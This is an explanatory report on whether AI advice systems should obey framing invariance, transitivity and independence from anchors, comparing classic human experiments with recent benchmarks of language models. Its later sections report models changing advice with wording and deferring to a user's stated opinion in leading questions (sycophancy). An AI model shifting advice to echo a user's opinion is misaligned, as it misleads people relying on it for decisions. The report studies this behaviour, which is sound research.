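# Should AI advisors be held to standards of consistent choice that people break?

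## What the three requirements say, and how far people meet them

An AI advisor is a system, usually a large language model, that recommends an option to a person who then decides. Suppose a user with lung cancer asks one whether to have surgery or radiation therapy, and types in the figures from a hospital leaflet. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the operation and recovery, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. Of 100 who have radiation, all live through the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. The advisor recommends surgery. A week later she finds another leaflet, which gives the same results as deaths instead of survivors: 10, 32 and 66 for surgery, and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. She asks again using these figures, and the advisor recommends radiation.

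People's choices, too, change with how the same outcomes are described. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues in which 18 percent of respondents who saw survival figures favoured radiation, compared with 44 percent of those who saw the number of deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

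Decision theorists use the term framing invariance for the requirement that two descriptions of the same decision problem lead to the same choice, or the same advice. It is often grouped with two other requirements. Transitivity requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to also prefer A to C. An anchor is a number that someone sees before making a judgment, and the judgment may drift towards it. Independence from irrelevant anchors requires that the answer to a question stay the same when the anchor carries no information about it. In this report, an advisor is consistent if it meets all three requirements. Its users mostly don't, which raises the question of whether anyone should demand this of the advisor.

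### The definitions

Transitivity is a property of a preference relation, ≽, which describes how a person ranks pairs of options. A ≽ B means that she finds A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B holds but B ≽ A does not, she strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, she is indifferent. The relation is complete if, for every pair of options A and B, at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds. It is transitive if A ≽ C holds whenever A ≽ B and B ≽ C do.

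Completeness is not one of the three requirements. Someone who cannot rank a job abroad against a job near her parents has incomplete preferences, but that does not make them contradictory.

A utility function assigns a number u to each option so that A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). No utility function can represent a strict cycle, because A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), and no number is greater than itself. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, notes that a complete and transitive relation on a finite list of options always has a utility function. One such function scores each option by the number of options on the list that it is at least as good as. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, call a decision process rational if some utility function describes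 its responses well. They can therefore treat transitivity as a test of rationality for both people and language models.

Let a(d) be the option the advisor recommends after reading description d. Framing invariance holds if a(d) = a(d′) whenever d and d′ describe the same decision problem. The option is the treatment itself, regardless of its letter or position in the text. Almost all the difficulty is in deciding when two descriptions present the same problem. For Tversky and Kahneman, they do if the person deciding would see them as equivalent on reflection, and her choices should then match even if she never reflects.

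For anchors, let J(q, n) be the answer a person or system gives to a question q after seeing the number n. The number carries no information about q if each possible answer is as probable given n as it is without n. In that case, J(q, n) should equal the answer the same person or system would give without seeing any number.

These definitions assume that the same question always gets the same answer. But the answers of both people and language models vary from one occasion to the next, so researchers have to restate a requirement in terms of probabilities before they can test it. Much of the dispute over how well people satisfy transitivity is about how to restate it.

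### Two principles with similar names

Independence from irrelevant anchors is easy to confuse with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an option not reverse the ranking of two others. If the advisor ranks surgery above radiation, learning that a drug trial is also open should not lead it to rank radiation above surgery. Sellers who add decoy options rely on customers breaking this rule. An anchor is an irrelevant number that is introduced while the options stay the same.

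Another requirement is the independence axiom of expected utility theory, the theory that a rational person ranks risky options by the probability-weighted average of their utilities. Under this axiom, which Tversky and Kahneman call cancellation, she should ignore any circumstance in which her options have the same outcome. If she prefers A to B, she should prefer "A if it rains tomorrow, otherwise nothing" to "B if it rains tomorrow, otherwise nothing".

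*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports an experiment that separates this axiom from framing invariance. One participant in ten played for real money.

- Of 77 people, 78 percent took a sure $30 over an 80 percent chance of $45.
- Of 81 others, 42 percent took a 25 percent chance of $30 over a 20 percent chance of $45. These are the first two prospects with both chances divided by four.
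- A further 85 faced a game with a 75 percent chance of ending at once with nothing. If it went on, they would get either a sure $30 or an 80 percent chance of $45, and they had to pick which before it started. Here 74 percent took the $30.

Multiplying the probabilities in the two-stage game gives the same choice as the one between 25 and 20 percent chances, so the gap between 74 and 42 percent is a framing effect. The gap between 78 and 42 percent violates the independence axiom, under which dividing both chances by the same number should not change the choice. An advisor that recommended the sure $30 in the first problem and the chance of $45 in both versions of the other would break the axiom but none of the three requirements. Consistency in this sense is therefore a weaker standard than expected utility theory.

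### How people do

The best-known framing experiment is also in the 1981 article. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 students to imagine a disease that threatened to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The sure programme was the choice of 72 percent of the students. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under the sure programme, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22 percent chose the sure programme.

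Each student saw only one version, so the experiment did not show any individual making contradictory choices. But if the two groups were alike, subtracting one group's percentage from the other's shows that at least 50 percent of such people would take the sure programme in one wording and the gamble in the other. The same subtraction gives at least 26 percent for the lung cancer figures. These results come from particular questionnaires and do not measure how often wording changes people's decisions in daily life, but Tversky and Kahneman also saw the disease reversal among university faculty and physicians.

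They explain this with prospect theory, a model in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit matters less than the one before. The wording sets the reference point. When the outcomes are described as lives saved, saving 200 feels like more than a third of saving 600, so the sure programme looks good. When they are described as deaths, losing 400 feels like more than two-thirds of losing 600, so the sure programme looks bad.

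Another problem shows what this can cost. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions at once. In one, 84 percent preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000. In the other, 87 percent preferred a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Seventy-three percent chose both popular options, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent chose both unpopular options, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, and so are ten dollars better whatever happens. When the experimenters showed the combined options to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one. People made similar mistakes in a modified version with real payoffs.

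In the standard anchoring study, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The experimenter first spun a wheel of fortune in front of them and asked whether the true figure was above or below the number it landed on. They then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that saw a 10 and 45 percent in the group that saw a 65, so the gap between the medians was a little over a third of the gap between the wheel numbers. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

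An anchor can also come from a person's own half-finished arithmetic. The same article describes high school students who had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Because both lines describe the same quantity, the difference is also a framing effect, which shows that the requirements can overlap.

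The evidence on transitivity is more complicated. Tversky began with a rule that looks sensible but can produce circular preferences. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that the test is imprecise. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, he prefers the higher scorer. Otherwise, he prefers the more experienced applicant. Suppose three applicants have IQs of 120, 123 and 126, and six, four and two years of experience, respectively. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of their experience. But he prefers the third to the first, because their scores differ by 6 points.

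To see whether people do this, Tversky made a list of five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each gamble had a prize 25 cents smaller than the one before it and a 1/24 higher chance of winning. The cards showed the chances only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay, while the first and last looked clearly different. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight whose choices tended towards a cycle, and showed them every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. He counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. By that measure six of the eight had cycles, five of them statistically significant. One student chose each gamble over the next one on the list in 75, 85, 80 and 85 percent of trials, but chose the first over the last in only 15 percent.

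That finding largely stood for decades. In 2011 Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* that Tversky's measure could show cycles where there were none. Their example is a professor who teaches on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, in a different building each day, and always picks the meeting place nearest to her classroom. Her order is A, B, C on Monday, B, C, A on Wednesday, and C, A, B on Friday. Over the term she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. These totals form a cycle even though her preferences were not circular on any day.

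They proposed a different test, which assumes that a person always has some transitive order in mind but that the order varies. Whenever that order puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C, so P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) cannot exceed 1. The professor scores 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, exactly 1, and passes. A colleague who chooses A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent and A over C 70 percent scores 1.1 and fails, even though his majority choices are transitive.

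Few violations remained under this test. Regenwetter and colleagues examined 107 data sets that pooled choices across people and found four significant violations, about as many as chance alone would produce. One of Tversky's eight students violated the condition significantly. The team then repeated his experiment with 18 people and no screening, added two new sets of gambles, and collected 818 choices from each person. One participant failed the test, on both sets of cash gambles.

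More recent estimates are higher again. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) review Bayesian analyses of four replications of Tversky's gambles. These analyses use Bayes factors to compare how well a transitive model and an unrestricted one account for the data. The older tests assume transitivity unless the data reject it, so they detect violations less readily. The Bayesian analyses found strong evidence against the professor-style model for about a quarter of participants, and against Tversky's majority version of transitivity for a little over a fifth. However, the gambles were designed to produce cycles, and one of the four studies had selected its participants, so a quarter is probably too high for ordinary choices.

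Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use response times to distinguish nontransitive preferences from random error. People choose slowly when they are close to indifferent, which is also when random error is most likely to flip a choice. A cycle made up entirely of fast choices is therefore hard to attribute to noise. In two existing data sets, participants' majority choices broke transitivity in 20.6 and 15.4 percent of the possible cycles, and in 54 and 90 percent of those cases every choice in the cycle was fast. The most common pattern was close to Tversky's, in which people accept a series of small trade-offs and then reverse them when they see the whole difference at once.

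In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) even made cycles the most common response, using lotteries inspired by a mathematical curiosity. For example, three lotteries might each have three equally likely prizes: 2, 4 or 9 in the first, 1, 6 or 8 in the second, and 3, 5 or 7 in the third. Each pays 5 on average, but the first beats the second five times in nine, the second beats the third five times in nine, and the third beats the first five times in nine. Anyone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Birnbaum has since argued that shifting preferences plus ordinary errors could explain these results too.

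People break some of the three requirements much more than others. A change of wording can reverse the choices of half a group, and a number from a spun wheel can shift a typical estimate by 20 points. Genuinely cyclic preferences seem to occur in a minority of people, mostly on problems that researchers designed to produce them. An advisor would therefore improve on its users only modestly by avoiding cycles, and more by ignoring wording and irrelevant numbers, which most of them cannot do.

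An AI advisor could pass the transitivity test and still give inconsistent advice. The professor who passes it has a reason to switch between orders, because her classroom moves, but an advisor that switched between several transitive orders for no reason could pass too. It could tell the same user to take A over B on Monday and B over A on Wednesday.

### Three kinds of theory

Whether people's actual choices count for or against a requirement depends on the kind of theory it belongs to. A normative theory sets out how an ideally rational person would choose, and a descriptive theory sets out how people do choose. A prescriptive theory sets out which rules, habits or tools would help real people, with limited time and attention, choose better.

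Tversky and Kahneman argued in 1986 that no single theory can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate. A theory that includes invariance predicts that the same share of people will choose radiation whichever leaflet they read, which is false. Without invariance, the theory allows people to choose a cancer treatment by the wording of a leaflet, and nobody accepts that as a standard of rationality. Tversky and Kahneman classed prospect theory firmly as descriptive.

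Economists had often weakened a norm when data showed people breaking it. Many theorists dropped the independence axiom for this reason, and some also dropped transitivity, for example in theories where an option's appeal depends on how much a person would regret passing up the alternative. Tversky and Kahneman argue that theorists can't do the same with invariance, because nobody would defend a weaker version of it. They rank invariance and dominance (never take an option that is worse in some circumstance and better in none) as the most compelling norms, followed by transitivity, which "could be questioned", and then the independence axiom. In experiments, the order of how well people follow these principles is almost the reverse. For example, people break transitivity less than invariance, although theorists have doubted it more.

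The argument depends on its normative half, which is supported mainly by intuition. The best evidence for that half is probably the problem with the two concurrent gambles. Most people violated dominance when they had to add up the gambles themselves, but nobody did when they were shown the totals. People seem to accept the rule but fail to notice that it applies. The result is weaker evidence about anchors, which the three requirements don't cover, because the requirements concern preferences between options and an anchor distorts an estimate.

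The question about AI advisors is prescriptive. Tversky and Kahneman write that no adequate prescriptive theory should permit violations of invariance, but they don't define "prescriptive", and the step from norm to advice needs a separate argument, because even a correct norm can be useless to someone who can't follow it. In 1981 they doubted that people could combine concurrent decisions, such as the parts of an investment portfolio, "without computational aids". An AI advisor is a computational aid, so it may help people follow some norms that they couldn't follow before.

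### What a requirement could bind

The requirement that an advisor be consistent can apply to at least four things: its answers to one user, its answers to different users with the same facts, its model of what the user wants, or the user's decisions after the advice. Any one of these can be inconsistent while the other three are consistent.

Ana, the patient with the two leaflets, and Ben, a second patient, have the same tumour and both want to be alive in five years. In the first case, the advisor recommends surgery to anyone who sends the survival leaflet and radiation to anyone who sends the other one. Ana and Ben get the same answer whenever they send the same leaflet. The advisor's record of Ana's wishes never changes, and Ana has the surgery she decided on long ago. The only conflict is between the answers the advisor gives a single user who sends both leaflets.

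An AI advisor might recommend surgery to Ana however she asks and radiation to Ben however he asks, perhaps because of something in the way he writes. Neither would notice anything wrong, because the inconsistency is between users, and only someone who can see both conversations could find it.

The advisor could instead recommend surgery to everyone because its developer hard-coded a preference for the higher five-year survival rate, while its record of what Ana wants switches between "long-term survival first" and "avoid early death" depending on which leaflet she sent last. Her treatment advice stays the same, but the changing record causes problems when the advisor uses it for something else, such as planning her follow-up care.

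Even if the advisor gets all of this right, Ana may choose surgery on Tuesday, then read the deaths leaflet on Wednesday and ask for radiation instead.

An outsider can test the advisor's answers by sending it the same person's question twice or matched questions from different people. The classic experiments used both methods, with Tversky's gambles testing the same person repeatedly and the disease problem comparing different people. The advisor's model of the user is harder to test, because its answers can stay the same while its record of the user changes. Ana's decisions are her own, and she may have changed her mind for a good reason. If a rule held the advisor responsible for keeping her decisions consistent, its easiest way to comply would be to pressure her.

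## Framing invariance and when two descriptions state the same problem

Ana's advisor recommended surgery when she typed in survival figures and radiation when she typed in deaths. The argument that it should have given the same advice both times runs as follows:

1. The two descriptions carry the same information.
2. Only the possible outcomes and their probabilities bear on the choice.
3. Therefore, the advisor should recommend the same treatment after reading either description.

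Psychologists have disputed the first premise, and the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has disputed the second. A third objection is that the conclusion assumes, without stating it, that one treatment is better for Ana than the other. All three objections were first made to defend people who respond to framing, and they are less effective in defending an advisor.

### What a speaker's wording gives away

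The statement that 85 percent of patients survive a treatment is logically equivalent to the statement that 15 percent die. Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued that responding differently to the two is irrational only if they are also information equivalent, which means that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from the fact that the speaker used one rather than the other.

Speakers rarely choose at random between equivalent descriptions. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) review experiments that show this in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. In one, each participant had a full cup of water and an empty cup, and poured water from one into the other. The experimenter then asked them to place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on the edge of the table. Participants who heard "half-empty" were more likely to choose the cup that had started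 full. In another experiment, people described a research team to a manager, and were more likely to report its successes rather than its failures if they had read that the team was strong. A manager who gives more money to a team described as having 30 successes in 50 projects than to one described as having 20 failures in 50 may therefore be responding to real information about what the speaker thinks.

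Leong and colleagues tested whether such clues can produce a framing effect by themselves. One group rated a basketball player higher after reading that he "made 40% of shots" than after reading that he "missed 60% of shots". A second group estimated a typical player's record, and tended to estimate it lower after reading the "made" version. Members of a third group all read the same description of the player, which gave both figures, along with an estimate from someone in the second group. They rated him higher if that person had read "made". In a further experiment, people who knew basketball well showed a much smaller effect, probably because they already knew how often a typical player scores.

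This is a good defence of many people in framing experiments, but it doesn't help Ana's advisor much. Each of her leaflets describes both treatments in the same terms, either survivors or deaths. A writer who reports deaths may be gloomy about lung cancer, but that is no reason to prefer radiation to surgery. The disease problem has the same structure. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that such a defence has to show that the conditions in which speakers choose a description also justify how listeners respond to it. They know of no such evidence for choices between a sure option and a gamble. And like the basketball expert, an advisor that knows the usual survival rates for a cancer learns little from a leaflet's wording.

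*Description invariance* (Fisher, 2023) revises the principle to allow for such inferences. In simplified form, the revised principle requires a person to evaluate a thing the same way under two descriptions. The exception is when, as she understands the descriptions at the time, they might refer to different things, or to the same thing in different circumstances, and that difference would justify a different evaluation. A history student who doesn't know that Cicero and Tully were the same man can rate Cicero the better orator without inconsistency, because he has read better speeches under that name. But a shopper who has just tried on a dress would be inconsistent to rate its fit higher when the assistant calls it "the Givenchy one" instead of "the yellow one".

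Fisher's version makes violations harder to prove, because researchers must rule out readings that make the two descriptions differ before they can call a response irrational. For example, some people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the two versions of the disease problem describe different outcomes for them. This reading can't explain the whole effect, though. McKenzie and colleagues point out that framing effects also occur with gambles for money, where it is implausible that anyone takes a sure gain or loss as a minimum.

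### When the user supplies the words

In the experiments on speakers and listeners, the speaker usually knows something the listener doesn't. A doctor, for example, knows how a treatment compares with others, and the patient has to guess. With an AI advisor, the user supplies the description, and the advisor often knows more about the background than she does. In that case, her wording is mainly a clue about her. A user who writes that a treatment has "a 40 percent chance of not working" may be afraid that it will fail.

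If she is, the advisor ought to know, because how bad an outcome would be for her is part of the problem, even for someone who accepts the second premise. But her wording is poor evidence of that. Ana took hers from a leaflet, and may have been no more worried about early death when she typed in the deaths than she was a week earlier. The leaflet may even have caused the worry. If an advisor read "10 deaths" and concluded that she cared most about surviving the operation, it would be presenting the leaflet's emphasis to her as her own preference.

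The advisor can use the clue without basing its recommendation on it by asking her whether dying early is what worries her most. If she says yes, the advisor has learned something new about what she wants and may change its recommendation for that reason. It should then give the new recommendation no matter which leaflet she sends. It can also explain the risks of the operation more fully to a user who seems anxious about them, because framing invariance applies to which option the advisor recommends, not to how it explains the options.

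### Reasons that a description brings out

Bermúdez argues that a description can bring out a reason for or against an act, as well as report its outcome. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter before the goddess Artemis will let the Greek fleet sail. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez argues that he need not be confused, because he has two conflicting commitments and each description emphasizes one of them. A rational person in such a conflict should be able to compare several perspectives on the problem, and some framing effects may come from doing so.

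One reply is that each of Agamemnon's preferences holds only if other things are equal. He would rather obey Artemis than fail his people if obeying her involved nothing else, but it also means killing his daughter, and he still has to rank the whole act against staying in port. Bermúdez wants to limit invariance partly to bring the theory of rationality closer to what people do. Fisher sees little need for that until someone has shown that people often violate a properly stated version of invariance. According to McKenzie and colleagues, Bermúdez applies his account to problems of self-control, fairness and cooperation, but does not use it to explain the simple risky choices in the best-known experiments.

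An advisor can accept most of Bermúdez's view and still satisfy framing invariance. Suppose Ana's leaflets do bring out two real considerations, the hope of living for many years and the fear of dying within weeks. She then needs to hear about both to compare them well, so the advisor should mention both whichever leaflet she sends.

### When neither option is better

Suppose a user is choosing between jobs scored on pay and free time, and she thinks a point of pay is worth somewhere between two and three points of free time. A job that scores 5 for pay and 5 for free time is better for her than one that scores 4 and 6. But if the second job scores 4 and 7.5, her values don't determine which is better. She isn't indifferent either, because slightly improving one job still wouldn't give her a reason to choose it. McKenzie and colleagues, who supplied these numbers, think many real choices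 are like this. If she would take the first job under one wording and the second under another, neither choice is a mistake.

This objection is more fundamental than the one about leaked information because it applies even when the two descriptions are equivalent in every way. An advisor can easily answer it by telling her that her values don't decide between the jobs, which is accurate under either wording. If she asks it to pick one anyway, it can pick either, but it should keep to its choice when she asks again, because choices that are harmless one at a time can do harm in combination, as in Tversky and Kahneman's concurrent gambles. McKenzie and colleagues accept this example but doubt that such traps are common outside the laboratory. They also suggest that people protect themselves by carrying an arbitrary choice forward to later, related problems. An advisor that forgets each conversation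 can't do that unless it has a fixed rule for breaking ties.

Tversky and Kahneman also defended invariance by reporting that people want to obey it and are puzzled to find that they haven't. The later evidence is mixed. McKenzie and colleagues cite experiments in which Frisch (1993) asked people who had shown the framing effect on the disease problem whether both versions called for the same response. In one experiment 69 percent said yes, and in another 47 percent did. In McKenzie and colleagues' own study of a patient choosing a treatment, just over half of participants thought it was in her interest to be influenced by whether her doctor spoke of the 80 percent who are cured or the 20 percent who remain sick. Explaining the arguments for and against invariance made no significant difference. The team warns that such results may depend on how the arguments were worded, and mentions that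 another team got rather different results with a different method. People may also be wrong about this, but a developer can't assume that every user would want an advisor to ignore the wording.

### How often wording changes a model's advice

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) introduces FrameBench-HPS, a test of framing effects in advice about serious decisions. In one scenario, a user asks whether she should invest $8,000 of her $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. In one version she writes that there is a 60 percent chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and in the other that there is a 40 percent chance that it will not.

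GPT-5 drafted 288 scenarios, and the researchers selected and refined 240 of them, 60 each from healthcare, finance, education and careers, and law and consumer rights. They wrote each scenario with four chances of success (20, 40, 60 and 80 percent) and in three wordings (positive, negative and more neutral), which makes 2,880 prompts. Two annotators checked that the positive and negative versions described the same decision. Seven models answered every prompt separately with "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and scored the risk of the action from 1 to 5.

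The recommendation differed between the positive and negative wordings in 32.4 percent of the 6,644 groups with a complete set of answers, but it switched between yes and no in only 0.63 percent.

| Model | Recommendation changed | Direct reversal between yes and no |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
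| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024, is the oldest of the seven models and by far the most sensitive. Age doesn't explain the rest of the order, since GPT-5 changed its recommendation more often than the older GPT-4.1-mini.

Of the changes, 98.1 percent were to or from "uncertain". In 1,301 cases a model answered "uncertain" to the positive wording and "no" to the negative one, and in another 681 its answer went from "yes" to "uncertain". These cases make up 92 percent of all changes, so when the advice changed, the negative wording nearly always made it more discouraging. The negative wording also raised the models' risk scores, by about half a point when the chance of success was 20 percent and by a tenth of a point when it was 80 percent. Three people compared 140 pairs of answers without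 knowing which wording the model had seen, and they too rated the answers to the negative wording as presenting more risk, and as more directive.

These models would therefore seldom give a user opposite advice, as Ana's advisor did. The smaller changes can still matter to someone who is hesitating, and for many of the prompts it is fairly clear which answer is better. The startup question leaves out how much she could gain and whether she could lose the whole $8,000, so "uncertain" is a sensible answer in either wording. In the most common change, the negative wording produced a firm "no" that the facts hardly support. In the next most common, the positive wording produced an equally unsupported "yes".

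Zhang and colleagues ran a second test to see how much of the disagreement was ordinary variation between runs. They rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a more conversational style and ran each prompt three times on three of the models. Answers to the same wording disagreed in 7.1 percent of comparisons, while answers to different wordings disagreed in 34.3 percent.

The two wordings are less clearly equivalent in Sher and McKenzie's sense. The annotators checked that the probabilities matched and that neither version added an evaluative cue. But *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components*, a study of how speakers choose between descriptions, uses almost the same pair to introduce the idea that logically equivalent descriptions may not be informationally equivalent. Its example is a course with a success rate of 60 percent or a failure rate of 40 percent. Every FrameBench-HPS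 prompt is also written as the user's own question, so a model that reacts to the word "not" would give the same results as one that infers that the user is worried. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by putting the sentence in a leaflet that the user pastes in, since its wording would then be little evidence of how she feels.

### Rewriting the question

Zhang and colleagues also tried two ways of reducing the effect on the same 32 scenarios. The first was canonicalization, or rewriting a question into a standard form before the advisor answers it. Their standard form gave both probabilities in one sentence, with the chance of a positive outcome first. The second was an instruction to work out both probabilities and base the advice on them, whatever the phrasing. The recommendation changed between wordings in 34.2 percent of pairs with neither method, 22.8 percent with the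 instruction, and 6.7 percent with canonicalization.

Canonicalization lowered the figure to 6.7 percent without making the models any less sensitive to wording. It turns both wordings into the same sentence, so the model receives the same prompt twice, and the remaining 6.7 percent is about what chance variation would produce. The instruction is a better test of the models' sensitivity because they still saw the original words. They changed their recommendation in over a fifth of pairs even after being told exactly what to ignore.

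People also respond differently when they see both halves of the description. In the disease problem, the sure programme saves 200 people, and the usual wording doesn't mention the other 400. Kühberger found in 1995 that the framing effect disappeared when he mentioned them. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* reports that filling in the missing half, or cutting the gamble's description down to match, radically changes the effect.

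Canonicalization is probably the most practical remedy so far for simple probabilities, but it has drawbacks outside an experiment. Zhang and colleagues knew which sentence held the probability and what its complement was. A working advisor would have to work these out from a long, untidy message, and a mistake could change the problem it solves. The standard form has to put one number first, and order alone can matter, as it does when language models answer moral dilemmas. Rewriting also removes any hint of what worries the user. The advisor could keep her original message alongside the rewritten one, but then the model would again be exposed to the original wording. Developers could instead train the model to answer equivalent questions alike, which would leave her message intact.

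Methods of this kind cannot show which answer was right. The standard form might produce "no" every time when the right answer was "uncertain". Zhang and colleagues did not assess whether the advice was good.

### Questions that contain an opinion

Many studies of wording effects change more than the wording. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models clinical trial abstracts and a question a patient might ask about the treatment. The questions came in 6,614 pairs, each with a positive and a negative version, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?". Another model recorded which way the evidence pointed according to each answer.

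On the main set of questions, the answers to the positive and negative versions agreed 72.0 percent of the time. When a model answered the same positive question twice, its answers agreed 76.2 percent of the time. Changing the question therefore lowered agreement by about four percentage points, while almost a quarter of the pairs disagreed even when the question stayed the same. Some of that disagreement may come from the model that judged the answers.

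The gap was larger in four-turn conversations. The user first asked how effective or how ineffective the treatment was, then mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, then drew a conclusion and asked the model to confirm it, and finally thanked the model for a recommendation it might not have made. Agreement was 70.7 percent between positive and negative conversations and 78.4 percent between two positive ones, a gap of 7.7 points. For single questions, the figures were 72.4 and 75.4 percent, a gap of 3 points.

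A user who asks for confirmation has told the model what she thinks. An answer that follows her opinion shows deference, which AI researchers call sycophancy. This isn't strictly a framing effect, because the two conversations differ in what she said as well as how she said it. Other pairs of questions in the study also differ in more than wording. In one pair, the patient's doctor expects the treatment to work in one version and not to work in the other, and a doctor's opinion can be evidence. In another, the user requests studies that show the treatment is good in one version and studies that show it is harmful in the other, and a model could correctly find both.

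| Pair of wordings | What differs | What a changed answer would be |
|---|---|---|
| "60% chance it will work" / "40% chance it won't" | The words, and perhaps what they suggest about the user | A framing effect, if they suggest nothing relevant |
| "So I should get it, right?" / "So I should avoid it, right?" | The user's stated opinion | Deference |
| "My doctor says it will work" / "My doctor says it won't" | A report from someone who may know | Possibly justified |
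| "Do studies show it's good?" / "Do studies show it's harmful?" | The question itself | Not an inconsistency |

The study's plain-language questions come closest to neutral rewording, because they were only about whether a treatment works or how effective it is. On these, agreement was 71.9 percent between positive and negative versions and 75.5 percent between repeats. Some of this 3.6-point gap may still reflect deference to the patient, since someone who asks how ineffective a treatment is seems to have already decided that it doesn't work well.

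In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) studied the assumptions built into questions, on a larger scale. Their benchmark, FramingQA, has 54,756 questions about 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and simulated household robotics. In one case, someone wants to take a national chain to a small claims court and doesn't know which office to file against. Legal experts classed this as a question about courts. The benchmark contains dozens of versions of the question about this case, including "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a consumer question, correct?", and some versions add a detail that seems to support one of the options. Nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters answered the legal, financial and medical questions without reasoning first.

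On neutral multiple-choice questions, the models were right 55 to 62 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to between 70 and 90 percent when the question named the correct option, and fell to between 48 and 62 percent when it named a wrong one. The wording affected the smaller version of Llama 3.1 much more than the larger one. The 8-billion-parameter version got 84 percent right when a question simply named the correct option and 34 percent when it named a wrong one, while the 70-billion version got 67 and 61 percent. A misleading detail did much less damage when the question was neutral. The smaller Llama then got 77 percent right, which suggests that it was mostly agreeing with the option in the question rather than being misled about the facts.

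Kim and colleagues also counted how often a model answered every version of a case correctly. Models did so in between 1.4 and 35.2 percent of cases for multiple-choice questions, and in none for yes-or-no questions. The yes-or-no standard is hard to meet because each case has about 63 such questions on average. A model that got each one right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 4 percent of cases. These models averaged between 52 and 61 percent, not much better than chance, and most of them did better when the correct answer was "yes". Their failure therefore reflects weakness at the task and a tendency to answer "yes", as well as inconsistency.

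Kim and colleagues distinguish sycophancy, in which the model gives way to social pressure, from framing effects, in which it reasons from an assumption built into the question. This distinction between causes is useful but hard to apply to a question that ends in "right?", which both contains an assumption and reveals an opinion. When setting a requirement for advisors, it is easier to look at what has changed between the two messages. If the user's opinion has changed and the question is about the law or the results of a trial, the answer should stay the same, because her opinion is not evidence about either. If she is deciding how to live, the advisor may need to know her opinion, and a canonicalization step that deleted it would make the advisor more consistent but less useful to her.

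### A vote in two wordings

It can be hard to tell whether two descriptions state the same problem, even when you can read both. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models two descriptions of a vote, 20 times each. In the first, every living human must choose A or B. Those who choose A survive, and those who choose B die if less than half choose B. In the second, if more than half choose A, those who chose B die, and if more than half choose B, everyone survives. The models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials with the first description and 68.8 percent with the second.

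The two descriptions, which Wang and Zhang call logically equivalent, differ in at least two ways. If exactly half of people choose B, everyone survives under the first description, while the second has no rule for a tie. The first also makes clear that all of humanity is voting, while the second mentions only "people". Careful editing could remove both differences.

A third difference would remain, because the sensible choice depends on what other people choose, and they have presumably read the same description. Suppose they respond to it as the models did. After the first description, almost nobody chooses B, and those who do die without saving anyone. After the second, more than two-thirds choose B, so everyone survives and one more vote for B is safe. Someone who only wants to survive can choose A both times. But someone who also wants to protect the others, and knows how voters react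 to each description, has a good reason to choose A after the first and B after the second. The experiment does not show that the models reasoned this way.

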